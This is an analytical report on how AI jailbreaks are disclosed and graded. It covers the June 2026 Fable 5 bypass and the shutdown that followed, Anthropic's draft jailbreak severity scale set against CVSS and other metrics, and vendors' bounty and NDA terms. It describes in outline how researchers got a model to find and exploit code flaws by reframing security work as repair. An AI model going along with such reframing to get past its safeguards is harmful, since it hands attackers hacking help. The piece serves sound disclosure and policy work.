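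Vendors have also numbered flaws that users cannot fix. Microsoft began issuing "no action" CVE numbers for flaws in its cloud services in June 2024, and Google followed (CVE Program, 2024). Customers can learn from these entries that a problem existed, even though they have nothing to install. A repaired jailbreak of a hosted chatbot would fit that format well, although OpenAI would have to change its policy.

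Shared jailbreaks would still be awkward to number. Nobody has traced them to shared code, so the CVE Program's rules would require eight numbers for Inception and seven for Liddle's jailbreak. In 2003, one number covered OpenSSL and all the products that used it.

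## The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026 and the severity scale that followed

CERT/CC rated each of the shared jailbreaks of 2025 as low in severity, and the chatbots stayed online while their makers dealt with the jailbreaks. A year later, the US government restricted a single model over a jailbreak it had heard about roughly a day earlier, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The people involved disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and had no common way to measure it. Anthropic then proposed a severity scale that borrowed from the scores security teams give to software flaws.

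### From release to shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those on any other leading model.

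Researchers at Amazon tested those filters and found a way past some of them. Amazon was an unusual finder because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was also a deployer, offering Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. But Kahn (2026), also writing for Fortune, found it unclear when Amazon first got in touch and why it had decided to test the safeguards. Neither article dates the first notice.

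The government learned of the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources familiar with Amazon, the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to the Mythos models, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

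Axios describes Amazon as acting more deliberately, calling officials on Thursday night to share its researchers' report. Both accounts could be true if the report followed the conversation. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

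Sources gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models, and their Anthropic source said it came without warning.

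David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on X the next day, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. His post was a second-hand account, based on what he had gathered from people inside and outside government. Still, it is consistent with Anthropic's argument on Friday that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Officials who thought the jailbreak was dangerous could easily have taken that argument as a refusal to fix it.

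A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived between 5 and 5.30 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export, even inside the country, so the order would have locked out some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days. The next day, the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's researchers had found the bypass.

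In 2003, Brumley and Boneh gave their report to a coordinator, which passed it on to vendors. None of the accounts of the June 2026 bypass mentions a coordinator or an agreed embargo. The finder told the vendor, and then its chief executive told the government.

### What the bypass could do

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with known security flaws. The model refused to look for security problems, but it complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. To repair the flaws, it had to find them, and an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

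Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former security specialist at Microsoft, to review the researchers' report. She argued that the behaviour was not a bypass. Defenders need a model that can fix bugs, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm it works, and she called this the most valuable thing AI can do for defensive security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said the technique did not unlock the ability that made Mythos alarming, which was to find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack without human help.

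Anthropic had picked Moussouris, so she was not a fully independent judge. Kahn recounts that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her may have contributed to the export controls. If so, Anthropic already had the report before Friday evening, which supports the claim that Amazon told the company early.

Moussouris also described the technique in a blog post, including the researchers' wording, and by 15 June the press was repeating it. Anthropic had not yet released a fix. Publishing the technique that early would normally be a serious failure of disclosure, but Fable 5 was offline, so nobody could use the wording against it.

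Other people can test her main factual claim, because if weaker models can do the same work, the jailbreak gave attackers little. Anthropic ran that test over the next two weeks. It reports that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

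About 100 security professionals supported the same conclusion in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. They wrote that GPT-5.5 and Kimi, as well as Anthropic's other recent models, could review code in much the same way. Some of them worked for Google, which competes with Anthropic. However, they were describing their general experience with these models, and Kahn doesn't report that they reran Amazon's tests.

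A more important limitation of Anthropic's test is that it used code with known flaws, so it could not show whether the same technique would have let someone use Fable 5 to find new flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic has good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing special, but it has published less evidence about what a patient attacker might have obtained with the technique.

### The case for the government's caution

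Officials had about a day to decide, and they could reasonably worry about a patient attacker. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Kahn reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Officials who learned on Thursday that one filter had failed could not be sure by Friday that the others would hold.

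An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, it did not matter that weaker models could match Amazon's results, because the fear was about what else the jailbroken model might do. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the controls would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

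That case is weaker for Mythos 5. The jailbreak defeated safeguards on Fable 5, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards because Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully. Officials therefore learned little about Mythos 5 from the report, yet the order also took the model away from organisations that were using it to defend their systems. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order's legal basis was "very shaky", because the law behind the letter was never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

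Officials had other reasons for concern besides the jailbreak. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The government had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of those was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. Anthropic and the administration had also been fighting over military uses of the company's models, though Sacks denied that this influenced the decision. With so many causes, the episode can't show how bad a jailbreak has to be before a government steps in. The government might have responded less forcefully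 to a similar report about another company's model.

Officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to build guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no vendor can do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If every jailbreak were grounds for withdrawing a model, no model could stay on sale, so vendors and governments need to agree on which jailbreaks are serious.

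### The repair and its cost

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off.

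The fix was a retrained safety classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not cover other techniques. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group in the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department had just restricted the model over safeguards that its own testers rated highly. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim that in its post.

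*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published a month later by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the testers' attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. This outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak in general, though it was not a test of the repair itself.

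The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the reported technique, but Anthropic's description of the side effects supports the rest of her warning. RSA blinding only slightly slowed the service for honest users, whereas the Fable 5 fix leaves some of them without an answer.

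Anthropic softens this by telling users when it has blocked a request and passing the request to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws, so anyone who tries the reported technique may get much the same help from it. The retrained classifier probably did more to settle the dispute with the government than to keep attackers from getting that help.

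### How the severity scale works

Software security already had a common measure of severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic cited CVSS when it outlined a severity scale for jailbreaks on 30 June. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July that Anthropic had published a fuller draft. Anthropic was developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that had found the bypass was helping to decide how future jailbreaks would be graded.

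The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Scanners or other AI models can do the same | The model works at the level of an expert or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
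| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different kinds |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

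The first axis, capability gain, concerns skill at hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill at using AI models. If a jailbreak took an expert weeks of careful prompting but produced results that even the best human hackers would value, it would score high on the first axis and low on the third. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain, because an attacker who has to sort the good answers from the bad still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

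Call the four scores $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$, in the order of the table. If $G = 0$, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise Anthropic adds the scores and uses a table, written here as $f$, to convert the total into a level:

$$\text{initial level} = f(G + B + W + D), \qquad \text{final level} \ge \text{initial level}.$$

The inequality means that reviewers may raise the initial level but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, because a repair will take a long time, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unrepaired one.

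### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a December 2021 flaw in Log4j, which is widely used free software. The flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. Log4Shell received a CVSS score of 10, the highest possible.

Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. In two versions of the example, this happens in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak gets a higher rating. In a third version, it happens today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three versions, but in the third an attacker could find the flaw without it.

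Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, because the flaw is as damaging as ever on a machine that has it. CVSS measures the damage a flaw could do, while CJS measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. The example also clarifies the rule against lowering a score, which stops reviewers from marking down the result of an assessment but allows a later assessment to come out lower.

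The case for letting reviewers raise a score is clearest if the imaginary jailbreak finds only Log4Shell. It would then score zero for breadth. If it also took great skill and its finder kept it secret, it would score low on the last two axes, and its total would be modest even though it had exposed about a tenth of the world's systems. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this situation, with the example of a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even when the jailbreak used to find it is narrow or unreliable.

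Amazon's bypass is harder to score. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0. But if a government reviewer gave it one point for capability gain, on the grounds that nobody had tried the technique on harder targets, the other three axes would also count. The bypass would score high on at least two of them, because the technique took little skill and was easy to stumble on. One disputed point could therefore move it from "informational" to a level a government might act on.

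The scale could have made the argument in June more productive, though it would not have settled it. Both sides would have known that the main question was whether other available tools could do the same work, and someone could have started testing that on the Friday. Anthropic's comparison with other models came out after Fable 5 had been offline for more than two weeks.

### What the history of CVSS suggests

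Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, describes the main complaints about CVSS. Organisations came to use the score to decide what to repair first, although the basic score omits whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. The newsletter cites research that found choosing fixes by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a decision procedure that considers more of this context.

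Anthropic's scale avoids part of that problem, because two of its axes concern how soon a jailbreak could lead to real attacks. No axis measures whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, but Anthropic mentions active use in its plans for responding to the most severe jailbreaks, and reviewers could raise a jailbreak's severity level because of it.

A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that using EPSS can give the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be hard to build at present, because EPSS scores flaws that have CVE numbers and is trained on records of attacks on them, and the jailbreaks that CERT/CC published don't have CVE numbers.

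The risk also depends on how the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The CJS scale has no axis for this, so deployers would have to adjust the scores themselves. CVSS lets organisations adjust scores to their own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber observes that most never do.

Adding up the axes also gives a point for discoverability the same weight as a point for capability gain, so a mildly useful trick that everyone knows could get the same total as a secret technique that greatly helps experts. To make this kind of comparison, CVSS version 4's designers sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and used the answers to rank them from least to most severe, according to CISO2CISO's copy of the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide*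 (2023). They assigned the scores after that. Anthropic based its draft on its own experience and its partners' comments. It could also ask security experts to rank a few dozen invented jailbreaks and check whether the totals put them in the same order.

### Severity and shared flaws

The timing attack scored 9.42 out of 180 on CERT/CC's severity metric. CERT/CC's *Field Descriptions* explains that the metric combined factors such as how widely known a flaw was, whether anyone was exploiting it, how many systems were at risk and how hard the attack was. The scale was not linear, so a score of 9.42 does not mean the flaw was about a twentieth as severe as one scoring 180. CERT/CC typically considered a public alert for flaws that scored above 40, and it warned readers not to rely too heavily on the number.

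The timing attack was therefore well below the usual threshold for an alert, yet CERT/CC contacted around a hundred vendors about it. Despite its low severity score, the flaw needed broad coordination because so many products used the same library.

The CJS scale leaves out the number of vendors affected. Its breadth axis counts the targets and tasks that a jailbreak works on, not the models. Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, 0DIN, makes a different choice. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score runs from 0 to 10:

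$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD).$$

$BV$ and $BM$ measure how many vendors and models the jailbreak affects, $RT$ measures how easily it carries over to other subjects, and $FD$ measures how dangerous the output is. $BV$ and $BM$ together account for 40% of the score. A jailbreak like Inception, which worked on eight services, would score high on that part of the formula, but the number of services affected would not raise its rating on Anthropic's scale.

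| Scale | Range | Score rises when the technique becomes public | Score rises when more products are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's metric, 2003 | 0 to 180 | Yes | Yes |
| CVSS basic score | 0 to 10 | No | No |
| CJS draft, 2026 | 0 to 4 | Yes | No |
| 0DIN | 0 to 10 | No | Yes |

A jailbreak that works on several vendors' models might score lower on the CJS scale for that very reason. Capability gain depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, including from other AI models. If the same prompt works on eight chatbots, each vendor could argue that its own model adds little to what the other seven already provide. All eight could be right, even though the jailbreak made attackers more capable. To avoid underrating it, the vendors would have to compare the jailbreak with the tools attackers had before anyone found it.

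During an embargo, a jailbreak that a trusted finder reported privately can score zero for discoverability, and its score rises once the technique is public. A vendor that sorts reports by score would then treat the jailbreak as least urgent while there is still time to repair it quietly. Discoverability makes sense as a measure of current danger, but for deciding what to repair first, a vendor would do better to score each jailbreak as if it were already public.

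The CJS draft also covers only cyberattacks. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a universal jailbreak can work across unrelated fields. If one helped with both hacking and biological weapons, its cyber score would reflect only the hacking.

### Who decides the score

Resilient Cyber's main worry about Anthropic's plan is that AI companies would own the scale used to grade their own products. Because reviewers can only raise a level, a vendor can't lower it after seeing an embarrassing result. But the vendor can still give low initial scores on the axes, and a zero for capability gain makes the other three irrelevant. The capability-gain score also depends on a comparison that the vendor would usually run itself, with models and tasks it chose.

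The newsletter favours having an independent body run the scale and suggests OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its writer is a founding member of that project and admits the bias. The other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also people from NIST, the National Security Agency, MIT and the bank JP Morgan.

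The AI companies have instead moved towards a scale run by their own industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, which suggests that the Forum built on the July draft.

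A shared scale makes it easier for one company to challenge another's flattering score. Rivals have a reason to do that, but they all benefit if governments come to see most jailbreaks as minor. An outside scorer could be more independent if it had access to the evidence. In June, the people known to have read Amazon's report worked for Amazon, Anthropic or the government, except for Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen.

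## Where a jailbreak can be reported

Amazon's chief executive could raise the Fable 5 bypass with the White House, but most finders have to use whatever channel a company offers. In 2003, Brumley and Boneh relied on CERT/CC to notify vendors. In 2026, a finder who wants to report a jailbreak that affects several companies' models has to follow different rules for each company.

Suppose a researcher with no contacts in the industry finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to help with biological weapons and hacking. The researcher wants all five companies to fix it and would like to publish an account afterwards.

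### Paid programmes for biological and chemical risks

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, but they pay only researchers they have accepted in advance. When Anthropic began testing such payments in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

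Anthropic (2025) later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that bypassed safety classifiers it had not yet released. The classifiers were meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic limited the programme to invited researchers so it could give them timely feedback. That round ended in May 2025, and an invitation-only successor began the same month.

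OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to five biosafety questions. The prompt had to work from an empty chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

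People who find ordinary security flaws can earn much more. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is a maximum, so the typical gap is probably smaller. People who find jailbreaks can also compete for $300,000 in prize money in a Gray Swan contest to jailbreak leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, co-wrote the 2023 paper on transferable jailbreaks. But winning a prize does not by itself get a jailbreak to every company that needs to fix it.

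The NDAs are a bigger problem for researchers than the size of the rewards. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after the jailbreaks are fixed, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for AI companies and governments.

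Neither NDA clearly allows a researcher to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its models. If the researcher reports to OpenAI first, sending the same prompt to Anthropic or CERT/CC could break the agreement. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would then hear about the jailbreak only if OpenAI chose to tell them. The researcher would be safer contacting all five companies before signing anything, but might then not qualify for a reward.

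### Anthropic's open programme for hacking

The hacking half of the jailbreak is easier to report. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can take part without an NDA. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can send the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Anthropic does not pay for submissions.

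These terms are close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, but they apply only to hacking. That limit is odd for a universal jailbreak, which works for both hacking and biology. Anthropic's engineers could take a report about hacking and try the technique on biology themselves, so the unpaid programme may be the better way for a finder who has signed nothing to report the whole problem. A finder who has already joined the weapons bounty is subject to both sets of rules, even if the jailbreak is a single prompt.

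Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of outside pressure. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible way to receive reports. The timing fits this explanation. There is also a better reason for treating biology differently: a convincing report may contain dangerous instructions, so a company has good grounds to check who is producing and storing them. This justifies vetting finders and keeping the model's answers secret, but not forbidding finders to say, once a jailbreak has been fixed, that it existed.

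Researchers outside these programmes can still e-mail jailbreaks to Anthropic. The May 2026 version of its general bug bounty policy excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic gives an address there for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate slightly when they write that anyone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak. They are partly right, though, because Anthropic doesn't make clear which of the policy's promises apply to messages sent to that address.

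Until May 2026, Anthropic also ran a disclosure programme that asked anyone who found a flaw in several AI services to send a separate report to each organisation. Anthropic then closed the programme and moved its reports to the general bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty policy still allows finders to report similar flaws to other companies but no longer asks them to.

OpenAI's public option is narrower. In March 2026 it started a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities, such as hidden text that takes control of someone else's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people who find them to its private programmes. It may still reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete repair. The researcher's jailbreak could easily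 meet the harm condition, but the repair condition is harder to meet when the repair means retraining a model or a classifier.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google does accept three of its four categories of prompt attack, but sends complaints about the content of a model's answers to other channels.

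Google says a programme built around individual reports is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, which carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither option lets users explain how they produced the answer, which an engineer would need to know to fix more than one example.

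A report about one jailbreak can be useful, though Google has a point about the underlying weakness, which nobody has removed. Anthropic, for example, blocked the technique in Amazon's report within three weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even a company that can't fix a jailbreak quickly could search its records for people using it.

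SpaceXAI gives an address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, and included screenshots of several very harmful answers. One screenshot showed clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, in redacted form. He received only an automated reply.

A company can act on a report without replying, so we can't tell from one unanswered message whether anyone read it or fixed the jailbreak. The finder couldn't tell either, so he did not know whether publishing would put anyone at risk, whether other vendors needed a warning, or whether he should try again.

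Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record that they knew about a danger could help prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who described this incentive in 2024. They also cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm, though the company later retreated from that position. This shows that companies care about liability, but it is not evidence that liability explains SpaceXAI's silence, which an understaffed inbox would also explain.

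| Channel | Who can report | Reward | Telling other vendors | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Unclear under the NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | None | Allowed | Allowed once both sides agree the timing |
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Unclear under the NDA | The NDA covers everything |
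| Google's feedback tools | Any user | None | No NDA | No NDA |
| SpaceXAI's safety address | Anyone | None | No NDA | No NDA |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | – | – | – |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | None | CERT/CC notifies them | Generally after 45 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic will study a biological jailbreak and pay for it, and in return they control what the finder can say. Google and SpaceXAI don't ask for an NDA, but they don't promise a useful reply either.

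### Legal protection and replies

Confirming that the jailbreak works on five services breaks the companies' terms of service, because the researcher has to get forbidden answers from each one. Security researchers have the same problem when they probe a company's servers, so many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow certain rules.

In its general bug bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, and it decides what counts as good faith. Researchers must not exploit a flaw further than they need to in order to prove it exists, and must not demand payment as a condition of disclosure. The policy is mainly about infrastructure and code, so it is unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks. Anthropic invites reports of jailbreaks, which makes a lawsuit against someone who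 sends one unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The promise is also limited to legal action, and doesn't commit Anthropic to leaving the researcher's account open.

The safe harbour also binds only Anthropic. The researcher tested five companies' models and would need similar protection from the other four.

Under the same policy, Anthropic supports finders' right to publish, but asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission, for which it sets no deadline. CERT/CC is a third party, so on a literal reading a finder who went there first would break the rules and could lose the safe harbour. Anthropic also says it will never restrict finders from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the simplest way to satisfy both rules is to tell each company only about its own model, but this gives a vendor little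 help in judging how widespread the problem is.

Under the terms, a finder who submits a report allows Anthropic to share its details with third parties as needed to deal with the flaw. This is useful when the flaw also affects other companies, because Anthropic can warn them without asking the finder. The finder, however, has to wait for permission before warning them.

Anthropic's policy is the most definite about replies. The company promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days, evaluate it promptly and make its best efforts to keep the finder informed. It alone decides whether a vulnerability exists, and its promises cover ordinary flaws more clearly than jailbreaks.

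According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from 5 December that links to IEEE Spectrum, a researcher told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he retried one of them, Inception, which CERT/CC had published in April 2025, and the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic did not answer his messages about it.

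This account is second-hand and gives only one side. If it is right, either the repair never worked or a later change undid it. A promise to acknowledge reports is of little use on its own, because a finder also needs to know what "resolved" means and whom to contact if the flaw comes back.

### The argument over confidentiality

The best argument for an NDA is that publishing a working jailbreak before the company fixes it could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and do not want finders to publish at once, but they object that the restrictions have no end date. Under older practice in computer security, a finder accepted an embargo of a few months and could tell other affected parties privately in the meantime. After the jailbreak stops working, a permanent NDA mostly protects the company's reputation rather than the public.

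Katie Moussouris, who helped make coordinated disclosure normal in the software industry, asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what was wrong with it, especially when payment was uncertain. Many commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, reacted similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. Some complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission, and one wrote that the subject was squarely within their interests but that an NDA was a lot to ask. These comments can't show how many capable people stayed away. OpenAI doubled the reward less than three months after opening the programme, but it didn't give a shortage of applicants as the reason.

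Strict terms can also drive finders away from official channels. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Others post jailbreaks on social media. Anthropic accepts reports of universal jailbreaks spotted on public forums, so it evidently expects some finders to post there first.

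Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. The finder could describe the work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected vendors at any time. They also want companies to publish their grading rules, allow appeals to an independent expert and accept reports all year. OpenAI already accepted reports all year for biology when the essay appeared. The other changes would require little of the companies beyond giving up some control over bad news.

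Their essay is partly about their own field, and both would benefit from better terms. Still, Gleave's account is useful because he is well connected. He writes that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to fix problems and don't promise to act. If companies treat FAR.AI this way, they are unlikely to treat an unknown researcher better.

An organisation that tests models independently can set its own terms for disclosure. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities from most flaws in a model's behaviour. It counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, along with the most serious weaknesses in safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Transluce gives developers advance notice of these vulnerabilities but remains free to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent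 evaluators, requires those that follow its AEF-1 standard to publish a disclosure policy. An individual could adopt similar rules, but a company is less likely to negotiate with one person than with an evaluator whose approval it wants.

### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several places

The researcher still has to contact five companies. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free, open-source website, is meant to replace those separate reports with one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) launched it on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, where they estimate that reporting a shared flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more of filling in forms.

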